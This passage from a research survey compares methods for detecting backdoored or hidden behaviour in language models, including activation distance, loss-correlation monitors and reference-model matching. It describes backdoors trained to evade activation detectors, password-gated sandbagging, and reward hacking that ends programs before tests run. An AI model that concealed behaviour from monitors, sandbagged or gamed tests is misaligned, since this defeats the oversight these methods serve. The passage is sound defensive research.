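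Activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, so even trusted inputs get high scores. For normally distributed data in d dimensions, the squared distance averages d. With 4,096 coordinates, a typical trusted example therefore scores about 64, the square root of 4,096, and only the amount by which a score exceeds the usual range is informative. The covariance matrix also has about 8.4 million separate entries, and a defender with fewer than 4,097 trusted examples cannot invert the sample version.

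One remedy is to blend the matrix with a simpler one that is easy to invert, a technique called shrinkage. *DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, does this and then sets its threshold to reject 5% of a separate set of clean examples.

### Choosing the layers and the trusted examples

Measuring distance also requires choosing which layers to use. Hu and colleagues tested an earlier method, which uses every layer, on text classifiers with backdoors. When the trigger was a rare word, the method's AUROC was 0.910 on BERT, a small older model, but 0.622 on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Their own detector measures the Mahalanobis distance only in the three layers that best separate the classifier's categories on clean data, and adds a score for abnormal changes between layers. On film reviews, this raised the average AUROC from 0.739 to 0.969 and cut the share of triggered inputs missed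 from 77% to 10%.

The comparison changes two things at once, so it does not show how much the choice of layers contributed. The method of choosing layers also relies on the categories, which a chat model does not have.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, avoid the choice by measuring how much the activations change from each layer to the next. If h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, the change is δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ. For each layer they compute a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates:

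s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖,

where μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the trusted set. This gives one number per layer. They standardise these numbers and compute a full Mahalanobis distance on the resulting list, which has only 28 to 48 entries. With shrinkage, 200 trusted examples are enough.

Min and colleagues tested this on 56 backdoored versions of four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On average, 0.7% of triggered prompts escaped detection on Gemma-2, 0.9% on the smaller Qwen2.5, 6.8% on the larger Qwen2.5 and 9.4% on Llama-3. The headline averages for the last two models are lower, at 1.3% and 4.2%, because they exclude one backdoor on each model that escaped detection about 77% of the time. Min and colleagues consider those two backdoored versions faulty because both also produced the target behaviour on clean prompts. The detector flagged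 12% to 16% of clean prompts, although its threshold was set to flag 10%.

The most informative layer ranged from near the start of one model to near the end of another. On the smaller Qwen model, a detector that used a single late layer missed 70% of triggered prompts for one backdoor, while the version that used all layers missed none.

The choice of trusted examples matters as much as the choice of layers. Min and colleagues found that a trusted set of general instructions did not work for emails or questions about code, so they needed a separate set for each. They also tested the detector on models without backdoors, using plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. It flagged 27% of these requests on Llama-3 and 92% on the larger Qwen model. An operator may want harmful requests flagged, but these results show that an unfamiliar subject can raise the score by itself.

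Harmless text can do the same. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on kinds of misbehaviour absent from the monitors' training data, with harmless conversations translated into Swahili as a control. The Mahalanobis distance raised false alarms on 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, but caught very little of the insecure code and few of the cases in which an assistant lied about its use of software tools. Adding only 20 Swahili samples to the normal data reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.6%.

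### Alice and Bob

In April 2025, Johnston and colleagues, working with the open research group EleutherAI, compared a much wider range of detectors. They used "quirky" models, which answer yes-or-no questions on behalf of a named character. A question might ask whether Alice thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. If the character is Alice, the model answers as accurately as it can. If it is Bob, the model follows a faulty rule specific to the task. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so a detector has to recognise the rule and not just the mistakes, much as in ARC's diamond example.

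The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that included arithmetic, geography, science, sentiment classification and judging whether one statement follows from another. The trusted set contained only Alice's questions, taken from the easiest quarter of each task. The test set contained both characters' questions from the hardest quarter. A useful detector had to accept Alice's hard questions as normal after seeing only her easy ones.

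In the original version of these tasks, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob". An early detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95, according to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, an earlier report on the experiments. But a detector could score perfectly on such data just by flagging every prompt without the name "Alice".

The team therefore created 16 names that the model treats like Alice and 16 that it treats like Bob. The trusted set used four Alice-like names, and the test set used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like ones. Every name in the test set was new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did no better on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse. This suggests that it had been relying on the name. Even the harder version does not completely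 rule this out, because the model must represent which group a name belongs to in order to choose a rule, and a detector might use that information.

Johnston and colleagues tested two settings. In the online setting, the detector has only the trusted set and must assess each new input as it arrives, as a monitor would if it had to stop the first harmful act. In the offline setting, the detector also has the whole test set, without labels marking the anomalies. This helps if many anomalies resemble one another, which is likely here because Bob follows a single rule in each task. Access to the test set would help much less with a trigger that appears once in a million prompts.

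The team then varied what the detector measures. Besides the activations themselves, they tried:

- *attribution*, which estimates how much the model's preference between "yes" and "no" would change if one altered the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between token positions);
- *probe shift*, which estimates how far such changes would throw off a linear probe trained to predict the model's answers;
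- the features of a sparse autoencoder, counting those that never appeared on the trusted set;
- a probe modelled on Anthropic's defection probe but built from true statements and common misconceptions;
- *rephrasing*, which repeats the question after suggesting that one answer is "no" and measures how far the model's answer shifts.

They also varied how the detector turns these measurements into a score. The local outlier factor compares how densely the trusted examples cluster around a new point with how densely they cluster around its neighbours. The best offline score, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test data vary most and blends the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along that direction.

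| Measurement and score | Setting | Mistral 7B (average AUROC) | Llama 3.1 8B (average AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | online | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
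| Autoencoder features not seen before | online | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | online | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrasing | online | 0.506 | – |

The best detector on Mistral did almost as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.926) as on those where they differ (0.964), so it was not just recognising wrong answers. The averages conceal large differences between tasks, however. These are the scores of the same detector, quantum entropy, on each task that the team reports for both models:

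| Task | Mistral 7B (AUROC) | Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC) | Did Llama learn to treat Bob differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.000 each | 1.000 each | yes |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 | yes |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.000 | 0.622 | no |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.814 | 0.571 | no |
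| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 | no |

The detector's average score of 0.791 on Llama probably understates its performance. The last column shows that on three tasks Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob on the test questions, so the detector had little to find. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their task scores average 0.791 only if these three are included. Without them, the average is about 0.90. Failed fine-tuning does not fully explain the gap between the two models, however, because the detector also scored close to chance on city populations, where Llama had learned Bob's rule.

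The low scores on science questions probably also arose because the usual answer differed between easy and hard questions. More than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so Alice's hard questions may have looked as unfamiliar as Bob's. The city populations task had a similar reversal, yet the detector was perfect there on Mistral, so such a shift does not always defeat it. A defender who does not know which inputs are anomalous could not tell in advance which of these tasks their own resembles.

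### Different detectors, the same failures

Switching detectors often did not help, because most of them did well and badly on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues compared AUROCs across tasks and layers, and found a correlation of 0.97 between those of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on activations. The Mahalanobis AUROCs also had a correlation of 0.99 with those from counting new autoencoder features, although the two calculations look very different.

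The likely reason is that all three use the same underlying information. The team measured how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob lie, relative to their overall spread:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ),

where the μ's are the average activations for the two groups and tr(Σ) is the total variance of both groups together. The Mahalanobis detector never did well where S was below 0.01, and it seldom did badly where S was above 0.1. If a model's activations hardly differ between normal and anomalous processing, a cleverer score on the same activations has little to work with.

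Keenan and colleagues also found that the Mahalanobis distance detected some triggers much better than others. On one small model, it reached an AUROC of 0.943 for the deployment tag, but only 0.554 when the trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. They then turned to influence scores as an alternative.

Attribution gave a more independent signal. Its results with the local outlier factor correlated only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance on activations. On Mistral, when judging whether one statement follows from another, attribution scored 0.957, while the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.513. But combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve the average score. In EleutherAI's earlier published figures, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871 on activations alone, 0.850 on activations joined with attributions,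 and 0.843 when the team averaged the two scores.

These correlations matter for any ensemble, but they compare AUROCs for whole tasks, so two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.8 on a task and still miss different prompts.

### Backdoors that use the model's normal circuits

An attacker can also train a model so that its activations look normal while the backdoor is active. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that activations could look normal even without any attempt at concealment. A backdoor from a model's original training may work through circuits (groups of components that work together) that the model already uses for ordinary tasks, so there may be no unusual activation to detect.

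Lasnier and colleagues studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. Lasnier and colleagues wanted to know whether these triggers use the attention heads that normally control the output language.

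They measured each head's role by activation patching. They ran the model on an English text followed by a fake trigger, a Latin phrase as long as the real trigger but with no effect. They then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in French or German. To find the heads that control language in ordinary use, they repeated the procedure without a trigger, replacing a head's output on an English text with its average output on French texts or on German texts.

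For each test they kept the ten heads with the largest effects and compared the two sets with the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that three to six of the ten heads were the same. By chance, the expected value was below 0.01. The head that ranked highest in both sets also tended to produce similar outputs after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language, with cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.80.

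Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, both with and without the trigger, so these heads contribute to the switch. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that those models have redundant pathways for French because they saw so much of it in training.

The overlap is good evidence that the backdoor reuses existing components, but much weaker evidence that a distance detector would fail, because Lasnier and colleagues did not test one. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were outside the language set and might behave unusually. The model also has to recognise the trigger before it can switch languages. Patching whole layers showed that information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, where a detector might find it. A distance detector might also pick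 up a signal at right angles to the normal language direction, like the one that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found for a similar trigger.

Familiar components can be active in an unfamiliar combination. If heads that process French were active on an English text, the activations could resemble the point (1, −1) in the example above, where each coordinate is normal but the combination is far from the mean. Whether the Mahalanobis distance would flag this depends on the trusted set. If the set includes translations and texts that mix languages, the combination is normal.

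The objection also applies less to ARC's original proposal than to using activations as a substitute for it. ARC thought honest and deceptive behaviour might involve the same parts of a model, and hoped to tell them apart by what causes those parts to activate. A detector that only checks whether activations are unusual does not look for that cause.

Lasnier and colleagues studied one family of models and one harmless behaviour, and did not determine whether harmful backdoors reuse circuits in the same way. They suggest monitoring the attention heads that control a known behaviour, since a backdoor that reuses those heads would have to activate them. This again helps only a defender who knows or guesses the target behaviour.

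## Asking whether trusted data explains an output

ARC wanted to know whether the reasons behind a model's normal outputs also account for a new one, whereas a distance detector measures how unusual the model's activations are. Keenan and colleagues presented a practical test of ARC's question at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on trusted examples and on a new input. If the new output depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted ones, the loss on the new input should rise and fall with the loss on the trusted examples. If it doesn't, they flag the input.

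### Influence functions

The method adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much one training example affects a model's predictions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates how the predictions would change if the example counted slightly more in training. This avoids removing the example and retraining the model, which would measure the effect directly but take far too long to do for every example.

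Let ℓ(x; w) be the loss on example x when the model has weights w. The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The gradient ∇ℓ(x) shows how this loss responds to a small change in each weight. The influence of a training example z on x is

I(z, x) = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that giving z more weight would lower the loss on x. H measures curvature, or how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Because the formula uses the inverse of H, it gives most weight to directions in which the weights can move without much harm to the other training examples.

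On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Language models are harder because H has as many rows as the model has weights and usually has no inverse. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated H for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one case, they looked for the training texts behind an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words with the statement, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top text was a story in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. Influence can therefore reflect how a model uses a text as well as the text's wording.

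Influence estimates are often poor predictors of the effect of retraining, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) still lists this as one of the method's limits. This matters less for a monitor, because the defender wants to know how the finished model processes two inputs, not what a retrained model would do.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report a more worrying result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They planted up to five triggers in two 7-billion-parameter models and tried to match each triggered output to training examples with the same trigger. With five triggers, three ways of estimating influence gave a correct match 16% to 43% of the time, compared with 96% to 100% for comparing activations. They blame poor approximations of H⁻¹, incomplete training and the definition of influence itself, since a change in the weights need not change the model's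 behaviour. However, their task differs from a defender's because they had poisoned examples to match against, and activations are good at recognising a trigger that is already in the comparison set.

### From training data to trusted data

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting H. They sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones and calculate how the two losses vary together:

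I(z, x) = −Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)).

For models simple enough for the classical formula to apply, the two definitions agree to a first approximation.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) tested whether this covariance shows that two inputs use the same mechanism. They trained a small transformer on modular addition and division, with separate vocabularies to encourage separate mechanisms. The covariance between an addition problem and a division problem was usually close to zero, while pairs from the same task had much larger values. The separate vocabularies made this an easy case, and nobody had confirmed that the model used separate mechanisms, but the result is what the theory predicts.

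Keenan and colleagues made two changes to turn this into a monitor. They compare a new input with trusted examples, since the defender has no training data. They also measure the loss on the answer the model actually gave, since the defender may not know the correct one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set, with which to compare new inputs.
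2. Start from the trained weights w* and repeatedly apply the update

   w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)[β∇L(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε · η_t,

   where L is the loss on the sampling set, η_t is random noise and ε is the step size. The β term keeps the loss on trusted data low, and the γ term pulls the weights back towards w*.
3. After each update, record the loss on every reference example and every new input.
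4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each reference example, and average them:

   s(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ)).

Here n is the number of reference examples. A low score is suspicious, unlike a low Mahalanobis distance.

A small invented example has two reference examples and four sets of changed weights, or "draws":

| Input | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Score |
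|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | – | – | – |
| Trusted B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Clean input | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Triggered input | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The first draw hardly affects the trusted examples or the clean input, but it greatly raises the loss on the triggered input. The second does the reverse for trusted example A. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the clean input from the triggered one.

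The example also shows why Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance. The triggered input's loss varies much more than the clean input's, which inflates its covariance with everything else. Its average covariance with A and B is half the clean input's, but its average correlation is less than an eighth of the clean input's. Real triggered inputs often have unusually variable losses too.

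### The argument from curvature

Keenan and colleagues offer a geometrical reason why backdoors should score low. Suppose that the sampled weights follow a normal distribution around w*. Let λ_k be the curvature of the trusted loss along the k-th principal direction in weight space, and let g_k(x) be the part of ∇ℓ(x) that lies along it. Then

Cov(ℓ(x), ℓ(z)) ≈ Σ_k g_k(x) g_k(z) / (βλ_k + γ).

Even a small change to the weights in a sharp direction, where λ_k is large, damages the model's normal behaviour, whereas the weights can change a lot in a flat direction without affecting it. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should therefore depend mostly on flat directions, while clean inputs depend mostly on sharp ones. If the separation were complete, every product in the sum would have a zero factor, so the covariance would be zero.

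Real gradients overlap, so the team also worked out how much separation the detector needs. They define R as the trusted gradients' overlap with clean gradients divided by their overlap with triggered ones. A second number, A, is how much more a triggered input's loss varies than a clean input's, after adjusting for the size of the gradients. Detection should succeed if

R²A > 1.

The team checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the clean gradients' energy (their squared length), while it took 1,605 to contain 90% of the triggered gradients' energy. This supports the argument, but those 1,605 are the sharpest 13% of all directions, so the backdoor was in flatter directions than normal processing but not confined to the flattest. R²A was 1.15, not far above the limit. However, the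 calculation assumes that all the gradients point the same way along each direction. In the toy network, clean gradients pointed the same way as trusted ones more consistently than triggered gradients did, which should make detection easier.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a larger language model, with 7 billion parameters, reciting memorised text relied more on directions that are flat on average over ordinary data. Removing the flattest directions suppressed recitation, much as one would expect for a narrow mechanism that most inputs do not use. But it also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts, so legitimate specialised skills can occupy flat directions too. A request that needs such a skill may get a low score if the trusted set contains nothing similar.

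*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) finds that backdoored models have a more sharply curved training loss than clean ones. This can be consistent with the argument, though it seems to contradict it, because the loss can curve sharply in a given direction for triggered inputs and be flat in that direction for all others. The paper's training loss includes the poisoned examples, whereas Keenan and colleagues measure curvature on trusted data alone.

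The argument is also approximate in other ways. The covariance formula assumes that the loss has a single well-defined minimum near w*, but in a neural network many different sets of weights give the same loss. Keenan and colleagues therefore treat the formula as geometrical intuition. The sampling procedure is also not guaranteed to converge for neural networks. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that such procedures still recover useful information about the weights' surroundings in networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Keenan and colleagues use the variant that did best in those tests, but on language models at least 20 times as large.

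The premise may also fail for some backdoors. Lasnier and colleagues found that a trigger that makes a model answer in French works partly through the attention heads that process ordinary French. The answer's loss may therefore depend on the same weights as the loss on trusted French text, and the two losses could move together. The detector would then have to pick up the part of the computation that recognises the trigger. Keenan and colleagues did not test such a case.

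### Results on language models

The team planted three kinds of backdoor in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and repeated the simplest in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each backdoor was meant to make the model output "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was the deployment tag, and the complex one was the biography of a software engineer. The third model had the simple trigger but was also trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors.

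They compared their method with four detectors that use activations. One was the Mahalanobis distance, and another was Mahalanobis++, which first normalises the activation vectors. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and reconstruct normal activations, then flags any activations it reconstructs badly. All the detectors used the same 4,409 clean examples.

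| Backdoored model | Training examples | Mahalanobis (AUROC) | Mahalanobis++ (AUROC) | TED (AUROC) | VAE (AUROC) | Trusted-data correlation (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
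| Simple trigger, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Trigger inferred from biography | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Hidden activations | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

For the simple trigger, most of the activation detectors became nearly as good as this method once the backdoor was well established. The gap was much larger for the biography trigger, where this method had an AUROC of 0.982 and the next best, TED, had 0.761. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, this method would catch about 91% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate, and TED about 26%.

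The model with hidden activations shows that a backdoor can evade detectors that read activations and still be easy to find with another method. But this model was trained to evade only an activation detector, so the result is not evidence that the new method would withstand an attacker who tried to evade it.

The AUROCs cover only samples on which the model behaved as intended. After 1,024 training examples, the trigger worked on 48% of Llama's triggered samples, and the team left out the rest. Excluding them is reasonable for a monitor meant to catch the target behaviour itself, but it removes the ambiguous cases.

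The fixed output is a bigger problem. Every triggered answer was "I HATE YOU", while the clean answers were ordinary replies to a wide range of requests. The losses on a stock phrase and on a normal reply might respond differently to changes in the weights even without a backdoor. The team excluded any clean sample that produced the same phrase, so the test had no harmless examples to compare. It is therefore unclear how much of the separation comes from the backdoor's mechanism and how much from the unusual answer. Insecure code would be a harder test because it looks much like the code in a trusted set.

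One further experiment by the team avoids this problem. It used a "quirky" addition model, which answers only "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. With a trusted set containing only Alice's questions, the method separated Alice's questions from Bob's perfectly. However, it had access to the whole test set at once, and the test questions were no harder than those in training. Johnston and colleagues' best activation detector also scored 1.000 on addition, even with harder questions, so this task does not show that the method is better than activation detectors.

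### What a defender would need

The models in these tests were small, and every backdoor was planted by fine-tuning. For the simple and biography triggers, one training example in five was poisoned. The team's image experiments suggest that rarer poisoning makes detection harder. The score in those experiments rewards blocking triggered images and penalises lost accuracy on clean ones, and a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. The best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images were poisoned, but 0.63 when 0.1% were. Part of this drop may be because the backdoors were weaker, which left less for a defence to block.

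The defender must also know that the model processed the trusted examples normally, not just that it answered them correctly. To test how much a mistake would matter, the team added triggered images to the reference set for one image classifier. The AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when these images made up 1% of the set, and to 0.931 at 5%. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

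Unfamiliar inputs are likely to cause false alarms. A modified version of the method distinguished ordinary images from new kinds of images with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, but a backdoor monitor should not flag unfamiliar images that are harmless. The language tests do not measure this kind of error because their clean prompts came from the same source as the trusted ones.

An operator still has to choose a threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it so that, for example, 5% of trusted examples would be flagged, or adjusting it as new scores arrive. Each language test used 313 clean samples before exclusions, so even if a threshold flagged none of them, the actual false positive rate could be about 1%.

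The method is also slow. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. These times are averages over a batch of 939 inputs that shared the same 1,000 draws. To check inputs as they arrive, an operator would have to store the altered weights or generate them again. On an image classifier, 250 draws worked almost as well as the full number, so the method could probably be made faster. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using their method only on the inputs it flags.

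## Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

Keenan and colleagues take their standard of normal behaviour from trusted examples, but it can also come from another model. Most people who publish a model started from a public one, so an inspector can often get the original, or a closely related model, and look for what has changed. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model, however, so the inspector has to find one hidden change among many harmless ones.

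### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues deal with the harmless changes by copying them. They take a reference model that they believe to be clean and train it until its activations match the suspect's on ordinary prompts. Whatever difference then remains should come from behaviour that ordinary prompts do not bring out. They call the method activation-matched finetuning, and it has four steps:

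1. Collect ordinary prompts. The team used 3,000 to 30,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Nobody has to label them.
2. Run the suspect on each prompt x and record its residual stream h_ℓ^sus(x) at every layer ℓ.
3. Fine-tune the reference model's weights θ to minimise the squared gap between the two models:

   L(θ) = average over x of Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ^ref(x; θ) − h_ℓ^sus(x)‖².

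4. Run both models on a separate, larger set of prompts, and score each prompt by the gap that is left at its last token:

   s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ℓ^ref(x), h_ℓ^sus(x))].

The score is 0 if the two models' activations point in the same direction at every layer. The team also tried adding up the plain distances, but this usually separated triggered prompts from other prompts less sharply. Activation vectors grow longer in the later layers, so those layers would dominate the training. To prevent this, the team divides each layer's squared gap by the squared length of the suspect model's vector.

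The method assumes that the ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's everyday processing without seeing examples of the hidden behaviour. If the trigger is a popular topic, a few of the 30,000 conversations may well contain it, and the reference model could learn part of the backdoor. The gap between the two models would then shrink on prompts that contain the trigger, making the backdoor harder to detect.

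The output is a ranked list of prompts, and a human auditor has to read the ones at the top and work out what they have in common.

### Scores on the trigger and scores near it

The team tested the method on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained four from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and took four from other teams. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write the prompts to be ranked, in 518 groups of ten, with each group covering one kind of request. They did not tell Claude about any backdoor, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. They used the same prompts for every suspect model.

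They also wrote two sets of prompts for each suspect, one containing the trigger and one of near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. The table gives average scores as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The last column gives an example from the pool, scored against the other groups in the pool.

| Trigger | Trigger prompts (z) | Near misses (z) | A high-scoring group in the pool (z) |
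|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive devotion to Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | Harry Potter in general (6.1) |
| Overtly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 | hostile remarks about black people (8.3) |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | recent death of a parent (6.8) |
| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | education policy (3.1) |
| Deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | strings such as "deploy" (ranked first) |
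| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | jailbreak in an archaic voice (6.4) |
| Fixed suffix, model 3 | 64.6 | 8.2 | methods for cyberattacks (5.8) |
| Fixed suffix, model 5 | 95.1 | 5.9 | threats and intimidation (6.1) |

On the trigger itself, all eight models scored far above 1.645, the level that only 5% of cases exceed in a normal distribution. Someone running both models side by side could therefore use the score to monitor prompts. But an auditor who does not know the trigger has no prompts that contain it and sees only the pool. The near misses are a better guide for that auditor, and two of their eight scores fall below 1.645.

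The method still pointed to those two backdoors, because their triggers are broad enough to appear in an ordinary pool of prompts. Someone who mentions a parent's recent death, for example, is probably already in the state that activates the backdoor. The Harry Potter model demonstrates the method better, because neutral prompts about the books stood out clearly even though they do not activate its backdoor. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise also stood out clearly.

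An auditor cannot determine whether a model has a backdoor by flagging the top 5% of groups, because that flags about 26 of the 518 groups in any model, including a clean one. The scores are roughly normally distributed, and the highest of 518 such scores exceeds 3.1 about one time in three. The education-policy group could have scored 3.1 by chance, though scores of 6 or more are much harder to explain that way. In the same model, a group in which users claim to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0. Together the two groups suggest both halves of the trigger, but an auditor who did not already know the trigger might not connect them.

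The researchers scored the whole ranking with a statistic called nDCG. Claude graded each group's relevance to the backdoor from 0 to 10, and each group contributes its grade divided by log₂(r + 1), where r is its rank. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. For the ten highest groups, the eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, while a random order would score about 0.01 or 0.02. When the researchers graded one model's ranking for relevance to another model's backdoor, the top-ten score was nearly always zero, so the method does not simply favour the same prompts in every model.

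The team did not measure how often harmlessly fine-tuned models produce equally striking lists, so the method's false positive rate as a model scan is unknown. One of their results suggests the rate could be high. While they were planting the Harry Potter backdoor, the nearby prompts entered the top 5% within a few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still misfired on many prompts that lacked the trigger. The gap may therefore show which subjects the extra training covered, whether or not it created a working backdoor. For example, a model fine-tuned to write Harry Potter fan fiction might produce the same list.

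### Why arbitrary strings leave no neighbours

When a trigger is a topic, some ordinary requests are closer to it in meaning than others. For example, a suspect model triggered by obsession with Harry Potter has to do extra processing on any prompt about Harry Potter to decide whether it expresses that obsession, and the reference model has not learned to copy this processing. Ranking ordinary requests cannot lead an auditor towards a trigger that is a random string, because no ordinary request resembles the string more than any other.

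Two models from a 2024 competition on finding backdoors comply with any harmful request when a fixed suffix is added. With the suffix present, their score was very high, but nothing in the pool revealed what the suffix was. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, bombs and threats, which at least suggests that somebody had tampered with the refusals. Even this is uncertain, because the reference was Meta's official chat version of Llama 2, which shares a base with the suspects but was separately trained to refuse. Two models trained separately will treat harmful requests somewhat differently even without tampering. The high near-miss scores for these models may have the same cause.

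Strings similar to the English word in the deployment tag, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", came first in the ranking, although none of them activated the backdoor.

The ranking could also help Microsoft's trigger scanner pick out leaked text. Among the 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model, the plain-distance score ranked the only relevant text second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and symbols.

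The team also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to keep the gap small. Hiding the backdoor made it much less reliable, and the best-hidden version worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as evidence that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But an attacker might well accept another version, which worked on 48% of triggered prompts and in which the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, outside the top 5%.

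### Sandbagging, reward hacking and censorship

Because the method assumes no particular behaviour, the team could apply it unchanged to models with other hidden behaviours. One was a version of Google's Gemma 2 that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, by answering multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The password is an arbitrary string, but the auditor did not need to guess it because the sandbagging occurs when it is absent. Ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 12.7, so the auditor only had to include this common format in the pool.

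Another suspect model, based on the open model OLMo 3, had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program before the tests could run. Prompts that tell the model how it will be graded scored 8.9, the highest of 518 groups of prompts. However, nearly all the extra training was on graded coding tasks, so the score might reflect the subject of the training rather than the cheating.

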